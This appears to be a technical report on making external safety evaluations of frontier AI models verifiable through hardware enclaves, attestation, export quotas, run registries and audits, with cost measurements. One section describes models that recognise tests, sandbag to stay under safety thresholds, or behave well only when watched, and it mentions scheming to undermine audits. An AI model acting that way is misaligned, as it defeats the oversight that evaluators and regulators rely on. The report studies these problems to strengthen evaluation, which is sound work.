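These weaknesses compound, although each seems tolerable on its own and AVERI knew about the first and accepted the set-up. AVERI could not confirm that the hidden code was unable to send AVERI's prompts out, so it had to rely on the operating system to block them. Google publishes the operating system's source code and expected measurements, and says that outsiders have validated the build process, but nobody outside Google can reproduce the build. AVERI therefore had to rely on Google, whose model was under test, both for the link between the source and the measurement and for the statement that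 the chip had reported this measurement.

The usual assumption that the host and the chip manufacturer do not collude would not have been enough to protect AVERI. Someone at Google who wanted AVERI's prompts could have started an enclave with an extra program that copies every prompt to ordinary storage. Intel's chip would have measured the extra program correctly, and a verifier at AVERI would have detected the mismatch. But AVERI left that check to Google's service, which could have signed a false statement that the approved software was running, without any help from Intel or NVIDIA.

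When Google is the model owner, host and verifier, "non-collusion" can only mean that its departments do not cooperate against the evaluator. There is no sign that they did, and Google has a reason to keep its attestation service honest because other customers pay for it. But the evaluator still has to trust one company's conduct, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The 2024 rehearsal, in which nothing was at stake, separated the roles better, with Anthropic as model owner, Microsoft as host, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checking the attestation reports.

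The tests did protect the prompts against accidental exposure. Unlike an ordinary API, the enclave kept no log of readable prompts that could later end up in training data, and a curious engineer would have had to defeat several systems to read them. Google could not have seen the evaluator's test prompts without subverting its own service, so Isaac and colleagues overstate the protection when they write that Google cannot see them.

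The easiest improvement would be for AVERI itself to check Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures on the raw reports. Trask and colleagues' general description of the method has each participant do its own verification, without a central service. With a host other than Google, two companies would again have to collude. But Google would then have to send Gemini's weights to a competitor's data center or a small neutral laboratory, and it may consider either a greater risk than the evaluator's doubts.

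The tests were also less blind than the name "double-blind" suggests. In a double-blind drug trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug, so their expectations cannot bias the results. AVERI knew it was testing a Google model. Its staff graded the answers, and some of them are co-authors of the joint paper with Google. A grader's opinion of the company could affect the grade in a borderline case, and encryption cannot prevent that. Google also knew which benchmark the prompts came from, so it knew roughly what kinds of danger they would cover.

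Bucknall and colleagues' term "mutual privacy" describes the tests better than "blinding" does. For real blinding, an evaluator could give several models the same prompts, then have a program remove the model names and shuffle the answers before graders see them. An experienced grader might still recognise a model by its style.

### Access to the model's internals

All of these trials judged the model by the text it wrote, which may no longer be enough for some safety questions. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. A model that behaves well only in tests would pass an evaluation based on its answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, likewise argue that evaluators must understand a model's internals to uncover latent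 risks.

The most useful internals are activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes from a text and passes to the next layer. Researchers can use them to train a probe, a small program that detects one property, such as whether the model is representing a statement as a lie. Evaluators may also want log-probabilities, which give the probability the model assigned to each possible token on a log scale, or gradients, which show how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly.

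Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort such access into three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What this adds | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or with safety filters off | Finds dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release | Little about the model's design |
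| AL2, grey-box | See log-probabilities and some activations, and train the model further on the evaluator's own data | Measures abilities more exactly and draws out hidden behaviour | Details of the architecture |
| AL3, white-box | See and change all activations, see gradients, and train the model towards a goal of the evaluator's choosing | Finds abilities that tests of the answers miss entirely | Possibly parts of the weights |

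The levels also cover how much the owner tells the evaluator, from minimal information at AL1 to comprehensive information at AL3. Time is a separate part of the scheme. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The code requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues believe that their levels match the code's three standards, with AL1 as current best practice, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as more innovative.

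At AL2, numbers that look harmless can leak details of the model. Suppose the model's last layer produces 6,000 values for each token, and a fixed table of weights turns them into a score for each of 100,000 possible next tokens. The evaluator receives all 100,000 scores, but they can vary in at most 6,000 independent ways because they are computed from only 6,000 values. After collecting somewhat more than 6,000 sets of scores, the evaluator can use linear algebra to count the independent ways and learn the model's width. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used log-probabilities to recover such details.

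Owners rarely grant this kind of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to internals "currently highly limited" and says that outsiders often get only an API, at the developer's discretion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at ICML 2026, proposes a "glass-box" design. It aims to detect problems that testing a model's answers cannot reliably reveal, such as suppressed abilities or dangerous knowledge that a developer removed only superficially. The weights stay in an enclave, and the evaluator requests measurements through a standard interface that returns signals such as activations but not the weights. Controls on what leaves the enclave limit how much of the model anyone could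 reconstruct from those signals. The design has three layouts that divide trust differently, so a model owner who rejects one might accept another.

The paper says that the measurement interface still has to be built and tested, but that the underlying enclaves are ready for production. Calling the enclaves ready seems optimistic for the most valuable model weights, given physical attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop.

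### The GLM-5.1 trial

Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, has tested part of such a design. Its researcher Alejandro Tlaie also co-wrote the access levels. The trial used GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs in confidential mode. It captured activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from UK AISI that works with vLLM, a popular program for running language models. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave platform, report that the enclave slowed the work by 33% to 38%.

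Most of this slowdown came from turning off CUDA Graphs, a technique vLLM normally uses to speed up inference. A GPU takes its instructions from the CPU, and producing one token needs hundreds of them. With CUDA Graphs, vLLM records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. The capture tool attaches small pieces of Python code to the model's layers, and a replay skips that code, so the researchers had to turn CUDA Graphs off. The CPU then has to send every instruction separately. In an enclave, the traffic between CPU and GPU is encrypted, and each additional exchange adds delay.

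For GLM-5.1, McCann-Sayles and Verma report separate slowdowns of 6.7% with CUDA Graphs on and 33.4% with the capture tool running. The times in the table appear to come from a different set-up.

| Set-up | Outside an enclave | In an enclave | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Graphs on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| CUDA Graphs off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| CUDA Graphs off, capture tool running | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

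The capture tool adds only a few percentage points to the slowdown, but that comparison is between runs that already have CUDA Graphs switched off. Switching them off made the model 3.6 times slower even without an enclave. The time rises nearly fivefold, from 0.445 seconds in the fastest set-up to 2.168 seconds in the one an auditor would use. An evaluator who needs access to internals should plan for that increase. A better tool could reduce it by switching off CUDA Graphs only for the layers under study, which McCann-Sayles and Verma leave to future work.

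The trial used GLM-5.1, which anyone can download, so it did not have to protect a secret model. It ran on Hopper GPUs rather than the newer Blackwell systems with encrypted links between GPUs. An owner of secret weights should ask what protects the activations as they move between H200s.

### How much could leak with the results

Once an evaluator can capture activations, the volume grows quickly. Take a model with 80 layers, each of which produces 6,000 values per token at 2 bytes per value. That gives

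$$80 \times 6{,}000 \times 2 = 960{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

or 960 KB for every token. If each of the 1,000 questions and its answer come to 1,000 tokens, the test covers a million tokens and produces 960 GB of activations.

A language model of standard design with these dimensions has roughly $12 \times 80 \times 6{,}000^2$, or about 35 billion, parameters, which take up 69 GB at 2 bytes each. The evaluator's file would be 14 times as large as the protected weights and would exceed their size after 72 questions.

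The size of the file sets an upper bound on what it can reveal. If $W$ stands for the weights and $E$ for the exported data, which is $B$ bits long, then

$$I(W;E) \le H(E) \le B$$

Here $I(W;E)$ is how much information the export gives about the weights, and $H(E)$ is how much information it contains in total. A 1,000-bit file can't reveal more than 1,000 bits about anything.

Real activations reveal far less about the weights than the bound allows. Neighbouring layers produce similar values, so much of the file is redundant, and the last digits are mostly rounding error. Much of the rest describes the text, which the evaluator already knows.

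The owner still cannot ignore the bound. A malicious export program can write the weights into the file and label them as activations, and 960 GB has room for 14 copies. Genuine activations can also help a thief. Someone who sees the inputs and outputs of a single 6,000-by-6,000 table of weights needs only 6,000 independent examples to solve for every number in it, apart from rounding error. A whole layer is harder to recover because it combines several tables with other operations, but an attacker could train an imitation on the recorded inputs and outputs.

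The most effective remedy is to do the analysis inside the enclave and export only a summary. The sizes for the same million tokens compare as follows.

| What leaves the enclave | Size |
|---|---|
| All activations | 960 GB |
| Activations from one layer | 12 GB |
| The average activation of every layer over the whole test | 960 KB |
| One probe reading of 2 bytes per question | 2 KB |
| The score out of 1,000 | Less than 10 bits |

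Averaging reduces the file by a factor of a million, but the evaluator has to know beforehand what it is looking for. If a strange pattern turns up, it can't examine the raw activations on its own computer. It has to submit another analysis program, get it approved and run it in the enclave.

The second remedy is to cap the total number of bytes that may leave. With a limit of 1 MB a day, an evaluator would need about 189 years to take out all 69 GB of the weights. In the 20 business days of the European code, it could take out 20 MB, or 0.03% of the weights.

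A quota has to cover all runs together. Trask and colleagues illustrate private computation with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. An enclave compares the two balances, outputs the richer one's name, deletes everything and shuts down. A single answer reveals one bit. But if one millionaire could repeat the comparison with invented balances, each answer would halve the range in which the other's balance can lie, and thirty runs would find any balance below a billion dollars exactly. Similarly, an evaluator who can run hundreds of slightly different analyses can piece together information that no single summary contains. Two evaluators who share their results can do it faster, so the owner may want one quota for both.

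The quota must also count everything else that leaves the enclave, such as error messages, file names and when a result arrives. The program can pad every result to the same length and release it at a time fixed in advance, so that neither its length nor its timing carries information.

Quotas protect large secrets much better than small ones. A decryption key is 32 bytes, a system prompt may be a few kilobytes, and the 1,000 questions would fit into 500 KB if they average 500 characters each. A limit of 1 MB a day on what goes to the model owner therefore gives the evaluator little protection. The evaluator has to insist that the owner receives only a few agreed numbers.

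To protect small secrets, someone has to review what leaves the enclave. The model owner knows best what would reveal its design, but letting it inspect raw activations could expose the evaluator's secret questions. The first values a model computes for a token usually come from a lookup table, so the owner could match those values to tokens and read the questions. The owner can safely review the analysis program before the run, and can have an approved checker inside the enclave reject any output that has the wrong format or too many values. If a person has to inspect the data, that person should be neutral and accepted by both sides. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe controls of this kind in Pour Demain's design, which restricts and monitors outgoing data.

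For the 1,000-question test, the two sides might agree on a short list of outputs. The evaluator gets the score, the number of unreadable answers and one probe reading per question. Each reading is rounded to one of 256 values so that it fits in one byte, which brings the total to about 1 KB. The model owner gets the score and the number of unreadable answers. The full transcript stays encrypted under the key split between the two sides.

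## Judging a finished evaluation

The test on machine 9 is over, and the enclave has signed a score of 870 out of 1,000. An auditor, regulator or customer may read that score months later, after the enclave has shut down. Nobody can send it a new nonce then, so these readers have to judge the result from the files the parties kept.

### The record to ask for

| Item | What a reader can confirm | What the reader still takes on trust |
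|---|---|---|
| Attestation reports for the CPU and GPU, with nonces and certificates | A key that the manufacturer certified signed these measurements and settings | That nobody had stolen the key |
| Reference values, source code and build instructions | The measured program is the published one, if the build is reproducible | The closed firmware, and the care of whoever read the code |
| Model commitment and manifest | Two attested runs used the same model | That customers get this model, unless the service is attested too |
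| Hash of the question set | Questions revealed later are the ones the program used | That the questions are good and the model owner had never seen them |
| Settings, such as system prompt, temperature and filters | Whether the test resembled normal use | Any setting that neither the manifest nor the measured code fixes |
| Signed output | The approved program computed this score from these files | Any grading by people outside the enclave, as in the Gemini tests |
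| Key-release log from each broker | How many enclaves received each key, and when | That the broker's owner left nothing out |
| List of every run started, including aborted ones | Whether the published score is one of several | That no other runs took place |

The reader also has to check that the items belong together. The public key that verifies the signed output must be the one in the attestation report, because otherwise anyone could have made up the result and signed it with their own key. The measurements in that report must match the rebuilt source code, and the hashes in the output must match the model commitment and the question set.

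Someone who steals a chip's key can sign backdated reports, so the parties should establish when the genuine report was made. They can derive the nonce from a public random value that nobody could have predicted, and enter the report in a transparency log right after the test. The report then cannot be older than the random value or newer than the log entry. They should also save the revocation list from the day of the test, so that a reader can compare it with the current one.

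A company may refuse to hand over part of the record. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by AVERI, the institute that tested Gemini, recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Readers can treat a missing list of runs the same way.

### The best of many runs

Selective reporting is hard to detect because each run has its own valid attestation report. If the model owner runs the test ten times and publishes the best result, the report for that run is genuine and contains no information about the other nine.

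Suppose a model answers an average of 870 out of 1,000 questions correctly, and its score varies by chance between runs with a standard deviation of ten questions, or one percentage point. Ten runs might give 856, 875, 867, 881, 870, 858, 885, 863, 878 and 867. The owner can publish the 885 even though the ten runs average 870.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that the best of $n$ runs is at most $x$ standard deviations above the average is

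$$P(\text{best} \le x) = \Phi(x)^n$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the same chance for a single run. One run has a 16% chance of beating 880. The best of ten has a chance of $1 - 0.841^{10}$, or about 82%. On average, the best run overstates the model's ability by these amounts:

| Runs | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points too high | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

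The first few extra runs bring most of the benefit. An owner allowed only five private runs could still gain about half as much as it could from fifty, so limiting the number of runs cannot replace requiring the owner to disclose them.

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) collected about 5,800 of these comparisons between January and March 2025 and identified the developers of the anonymous models. It found 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. The site did not require companies to publish the scores of all their variants.

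Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, to measure how much luck could affect scores. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

There is strong evidence that some companies could test many variants, but weaker evidence of how much they gained. In the paper's simulation, 10 variants add about 100 points according to one passage and 20 variants add about 50 according to another, which is hard to reconcile. The researchers also had no access to the final scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not confirm that Meta published the highest-scoring one. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard,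 and they disclose this.

Testing variants is a normal part of development, and the highest-scoring of 27 may be better than the others. Its score is still inflated if the company used that score to choose it. The company can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the variant and then testing it once on another set.

### Registering runs before they start

Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including scores for private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. An enclave-based evaluation can go further because the parties control when a run can begin.

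The parties can register the evaluation in advance, as scientists do with experiments. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends writing down the questions, metrics and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. For the 1,000-question test, the plan could name the model's root, the hash of the question set, the test program's measurement and the settings. It could also state that there will be one run, that unreadable answers count as wrong, and that the parties will publish the score by a certain date, whatever it is. They put the plan's hash in a transparency log, and both brokers release keys only for a run that carries that hash.

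Some evaluations need trial runs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives the example of an evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do, and who may have to change the prompts over several runs to reduce refusals. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guidance recommends documenting every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. An evaluation plan can set aside practice questions for the trial runs, so that nobody tunes the prompts on the questions used for the final result.

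Readers can then use a run counter to check whether the parties kept to the plan. The evaluator's broker already records run numbers to stop the host from repeating a run. If the broker also writes each number to a public log before it releases the key, readers can count the entries. Reviewers still have to check that the test program doesn't run the questions several times on one key. An evaluator that colludes with the model owner could also leave out an entry, although running the broker in an attested enclave would make this harder. The counter helps little if the questions are public, because the owner can practise on them privately.

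The results can go into a public registry, like the transparency log in the design by Schnabl, Beresford and colleagues. Their enclave publishes an entry only after the audit code has produced a result, so a run stopped halfway doesn't appear in the log. The parties can make such runs visible by requiring one entry at the start of each run and another at the end. If the registry shows four starts and one score, a reader knows to ask about the other three runs.

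Each of 27 variants would have its own model commitment, so the registry must also record who owns each model. Otherwise the entries would look like single runs from 27 different developers. Even with that record, an owner could register some variants through another company.

### Checking the quality of secret questions

Even if the record is complete and there was only one run, the score means little if the test was poor. A thousand multiple-choice questions about biology may show that a model can recall textbook material, but they are weak evidence about whether it could guide somebody through dangerous laboratory work.

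Researchers say a test has construct validity when it measures what it is supposed to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define the ability they want to measure and explain why the chosen tasks reflect it. The test should have many varied questions, at a difficulty that distinguishes between the models. If a program grades the answers, people should also grade a representative sample and compare the grades. The guidance also warns that automated grading tempts evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

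The same guidance recommends inspecting the questions by hand where possible and suggests keeping them private to prevent contamination. Outside readers can't inspect private questions, but a third party can check a random sample for them:

1. The evaluator puts the 1,000 questions and their reference answers into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The enclave includes the same root in its signed output.
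2. A public random value, drawn after the root is published, selects 60 questions. The evaluator therefore can't show only its best ones.
3. A reviewer who has promised confidentiality receives those 60, each with ten neighbouring hashes, and confirms that they belong to the tree.
4. The reviewer checks whether each reference answer is correct, whether the question has only one reasonable reading, and whether it fits the stated purpose.
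5. The reviewer runs the reference answers through the scoring program, which should give 60 out of 60. This would have exposed the bug in the public evaluation tool that marked correct solutions as wrong.
6. The reviewer publishes the number of faults but keeps the questions secret.

If 5% of the questions are faulty, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a sample that small gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. A reviewer who finds three faults can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is between about 1% and 14%. With a sample of 400, the margin would shrink to about two percentage points either way, but the reviewer would have seen 40% of the test.

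These faults can matter more than the differences between models. If 50 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 950.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to avoid crossing a safety threshold, among the behaviours that can invalidate an evaluation. Attestation does not protect against this, because the poor answers come from the approved weights and the enclave signs the score as usual.

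How far a result can be trusted depends on what the test measures. A high score on hacking problems the model hasn't seen before is good evidence that it can hack, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks. A low score is much weaker evidence that it can't hack, because it may be hiding the ability. In a test of behaviour, a good result is less reliable than a bad one, because a model may refuse dangerous requests only when it suspects that someone is watching.

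A reader should therefore look for signs that the evaluator tried to rule this out, for example by mixing test questions with prompts that look like ordinary use, training the model further to draw out hidden abilities, or examining its activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to investigate sandbagging in all but its lightest type of audit, using access to the model's internals. In January 2026 it estimated that AI systems were at least a few months away from sophisticated scheming to undermine audits, but those months have passed, so auditors can no longer assume that systems are incapable of it.

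### What a human review adds

People have to examine whatever the hashes and signatures don't cover, and a published review shows readers how much the reviewers were able to check. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a review that the security firm NCC Group did for Google. It covers Private AI Compute, a system that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone to process itself. Google wants the data to remain as private as if it had never left the phone.

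Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, starting in spring 2025. They spent 21 on the architecture, 20 on the cryptography that connects the parts, 44 on selected components and 15 on the public report. They did not review the phone apps that use the service or the AMD SEV-SNP platform, so their review doesn't show whether the AMD enclaves are secure.

The consultants reported 11 findings, of which three were medium risk, four were low risk and four were for information only. Two of the medium-risk findings could let an attacker exhaust a program's memory. The third was a timing attack that might reveal which user had sent a request.

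Some of their observations concern the tools that outsiders would use to check Google. Google's instructions had auditors compute one hash from three values joined by spaces, so "alice bob" followed by "charlie" gave the same hash as "alice" followed by "bob charlie". A checking tool printed back whatever text it received, so an attacker could make it display a fake confirmation. Google says it has since fixed the tool. The instructions also didn't explain how to confirm that the signing keys were the right ones, so an auditor who followed them would have accepted a signature from any key.

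The consultants had to take other things on trust. They couldn't inspect crashed programs themselves, so Google shared a screen and showed them that crashes left no copy of the memory behind. They reviewed more than 370 internal connections only lightly. They noted that only Google, and auditors it gave access to, could verify whether anyone had compromised the system's components. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

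Anderson and colleagues conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue employee. But it can't stop Google from exposing their data if Google "as a whole organization, decides to do so", because Google runs the central service that decides which software is genuine. The review is valuable because it states this limit plainly. The consultants examined one version of the session software and the network rules of 20 June 2025, so a reader has to ask what Google has changed since.

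### AVERI's proposals for frontier audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much deception an audit could have missed.

| Level | Length | Access | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
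| AAL-2 | Months | Some access to internals, company documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access, hardware attestation and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

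The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the proposal, AAL-3 is possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with large investments, and both dates are uncertain.

Hardware attestation appears only at the highest level, where it would cover a company's whole infrastructure. Attesting a single test is much easier, as AVERI's own test of Gemini showed, and could strengthen a cheaper audit. At AAL-2, for example, auditors would use statistical signatures to check that customers get the audited model. These checks often miss the substitution of a closely related model or a quantized copy. Checking a model commitment inside an enclave would detect either one.

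The proposal mainly argues that auditors should examine the whole company. An audit of the best-known model can be accurate and still miss a more dangerous one that the company uses internally. Auditors also have to know that nobody has withheld anything important, a difficulty the proposal calls the completeness problem. An employee could switch off a safety feature or carry the weights out on a USB stick, and no record of the 1,000-question test would reveal it. The proposed remedies include rewards for whistleblowers and an account of how the company used its computing power.

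Each audit report should state its scope, with any exclusions and the reasons for them, followed by its assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The conclusions should expire when the system changes in a way that matters.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to asking for this kind of record. It requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Internal validity means the result isn't caused by a mistake in the test, and external validity means it also holds in real use. A signed record of the evaluation code, model and settings would help with reproducibility, but a developer could also document these without an enclave.

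Illinois has gone further than other American states on audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and that it requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) specifies that the duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Annual audits are required from 1 January 2028. A first violation of the law can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million.

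LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises an Illinois bill whose audit rules cover access, reporting, retention and publication. As summarised, neither the European code nor the Illinois law requires cryptographic proof of which program ran on which model. An Illinois auditor could probably work from documents and interviews, but nothing in these summaries prevents the auditor from also asking for attestation reports and a list of runs.

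Two new California laws deal with who tests and audits AI. The governor approved the first on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028, the state must certify independent organisations that can test frontier models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A CalMatters digest from before the signing adds that the bill would let the state remove auditors who break the rules and would protect employees from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing.

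Certification doesn't determine who pays for the work. When METR investigated an attack on Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models, it used about $400,000 in API credits. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office notes that OpenAI provided the credits for free, and that METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. METR therefore depended on the company under investigation for both the computing and the model it used.

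## What verifiable evaluation costs small labs and open-source groups

The 1,000-question test needed a confidential GPU machine, two key brokers, a reproducible software image and people to review it all. Google can easily afford this, but a university group or a ten-person company has to budget for it. The cost of one evaluation is roughly

$$p \times h \times (1+s) + d \times w$$

where $p$ is the hourly price of the machine, $h$ the hours the test would take on an ordinary machine, $s$ the slowdown from confidential mode, $d$ the number of staff days and $w$ the day rate. Most published measurements concern $s$, which turns out to matter least.

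### How much slower the machine runs

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal speed for its Blackwell GPUs. In its own tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, speed ranged from 92.5% to 99% of normal across 14 settings and averaged about 96%.

Other people's measurements vary much more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models for Anonym, a Mozilla-owned company. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich with some funding and hardware from Intel, compared CPU and GPU enclaves. The most detailed study is *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in low figures, but they also report some very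 high ones.

Some of these sources report lost throughput and others report added time, and the two figures differ noticeably when the loss is large. If a machine produces 39% fewer tokens per second, the same test takes 64% longer, because $1/(1-0.39) \approx 1.64$. The table gives added time where the source allows the conversion, because renters pay for machine time.

| Hardware | Who measured | Model and conditions | Added time |
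|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B300s, TDX | NVIDIA | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion parameters | 1–8% |
| Eight B200s, TDX | Asad and Grunseid | The same model, answers of 256 tokens | 2–12% |
| One B200, TDX | Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 52–64% |
| One B200, TDX | Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | About 1%, at worst 7% |
| One H100, TDX | Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12–21% |
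| One H100, SEV-SNP | Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4–8% |
| One H100, SEV-SNP | Biderman and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, 4 to 16 requests at once | About 28% |
| One H100, SEV-SNP | Biderman and colleagues | 32 billion parameters | Under 1% |

Trask and colleagues didn't measure the slowdown in the Gemini tests and cited only NVIDIA's 2023 figure of less than 5%. Wang and colleagues rented the same type of Google machine and measured a slowdown of 12% to 21%. The two groups ran different models and software, so this doesn't establish how much slower Gemini ran, but 5% isn't a safe planning figure for that machine without testing. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity.

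### Why small batches cost most

Most of the slowdown in Pour Demain's trial came from the many instructions that the CPU sends the GPU each time the model writes a token. Asad and Grunseid timed a single instruction at 3.45 microseconds on a B200 in ordinary mode and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode.

They checked this on Qwen3.5-9B with vLLM's CUDA Graphs recording switched on. But vLLM splits the recording at every layer's attention stage, so each step still needs about 185 instructions. At an extra 12 microseconds each, these should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured time per step rose by about 2.3 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79.

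This delay is the same whether the step produces tokens for one question or for a hundred. With eight questions in a batch, it made each step 50% longer. Asad and Grunseid estimate that the penalty falls to about 15% at the batch sizes of a busy service. Chrapek and colleagues saw the same decline on an H100, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports it on an H200. An evaluator can use large batches more easily than a chat service can, because all 1,000 questions are ready at the start.

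But larger batches don't always help. Biderman and colleagues found that the overhead rose again at 32 or more simultaneous requests. This may be because the CPU has to copy the new tokens from the GPU after each step. Normally the GPU works on the next step during the copying, but in confidential mode it has to wait. This delay is why Qwen3-8B ran so slowly on standard software in Asad and Grunseid's tests. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker removes most of the delay. NVIDIA used such a patch in its Blackwell tests, so a lab that installs the standard release may get much worse results than NVIDIA's.

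Larger models also tend to slow down less, because they give the GPU more work per instruction. Wang and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model slowed down more than their 7-billion-parameter one, but it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters per token, so its steps are probably short.

With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds a delay that grows with the traffic, so larger batches don't remove it. Most of the delay occurs while the model processes the prompt. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight GPUs, with prompts of 1,024 tokens, confidential mode added 17% to the running time for answers of 256 tokens but only 1% for answers of 2,048. A multiple-choice test, with long questions and one-letter answers, is therefore close to the worst case. Running the same model on four GPUs halved the slowdown and still gave 94% of the speed of eight, so a small lab is better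 off renting as few GPUs as the model needs.

Loading the weights is also slower, at 3.5 GB per second instead of 51.6 in one of their measurements. At those speeds, loading 744 GB of weights would take about three and a half minutes instead of 14 seconds, but the enclave only does this once per run.

### What a confidential machine costs to rent

At the rates in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing*, Google's surcharge for confidential mode is about $0.44 an hour for a machine with one H100 at the spot price, a discounted rate for machines that Google can take back at any time. *Google Cloud GPU rental pricing* (2026), from gpu-cost.pages.dev, lists an ordinary H100 at $4.98 an hour at the spot price, so the total is about $5.42.

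Availability is a bigger problem than the surcharge. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, the confidential H100 is available only at the spot price or in "flex-start" mode, in which the customer waits for a free machine and can keep it for up to seven days. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* lists only three zones that have it. Spot machines are poorly suited to evaluations because Google can take them back partway through a run. The registry then shows a run without a score, and both parties have to approve a second release of the keys.

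Microsoft's confidential H100 costs $6.98 an hour in one American region, according to CloudPrice's *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5*. CloudPrice's *Standard NC40ads H100 v5* lists the same price for the ordinary version, so there is no surcharge. But customers who don't need an enclave can rent from other suppliers, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put the on-demand price of an ordinary H100 at $2.00 to $2.70 an hour in March 2026. A small lab therefore pays more for confidential computing mainly because it has fewer suppliers to choose from.

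Smaller suppliers are cheaper. Phala charges $3.50 an hour for a confidential H200, with a 24-hour minimum. *NVIDIA H200 deep dive*, a blog post by Fluence, another supplier, lists prices from $2.43 to $10.60 an hour for ordinary H200s.

Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to rent out a confidential machine with eight GPUs. Google's guide lists only single-H100 machines and one type with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, and Microsoft's *NCCadsH100v5 series* has a single GPU with 94 GB of memory. Phala's *NVIDIA H200 with Full-Stack TEE* offers up to eight H200s, and all eight would cost $28 an hour. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* summarises an announcement that Corvex, a cloud company, has had confidential B200 systems in production since March 2026, but gives no price.

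| Machine | Confidential, per hour | Ordinary, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, Google, spot | $5.42 | $4.98 |
| One H100, Microsoft | $6.98 | $6.98 |
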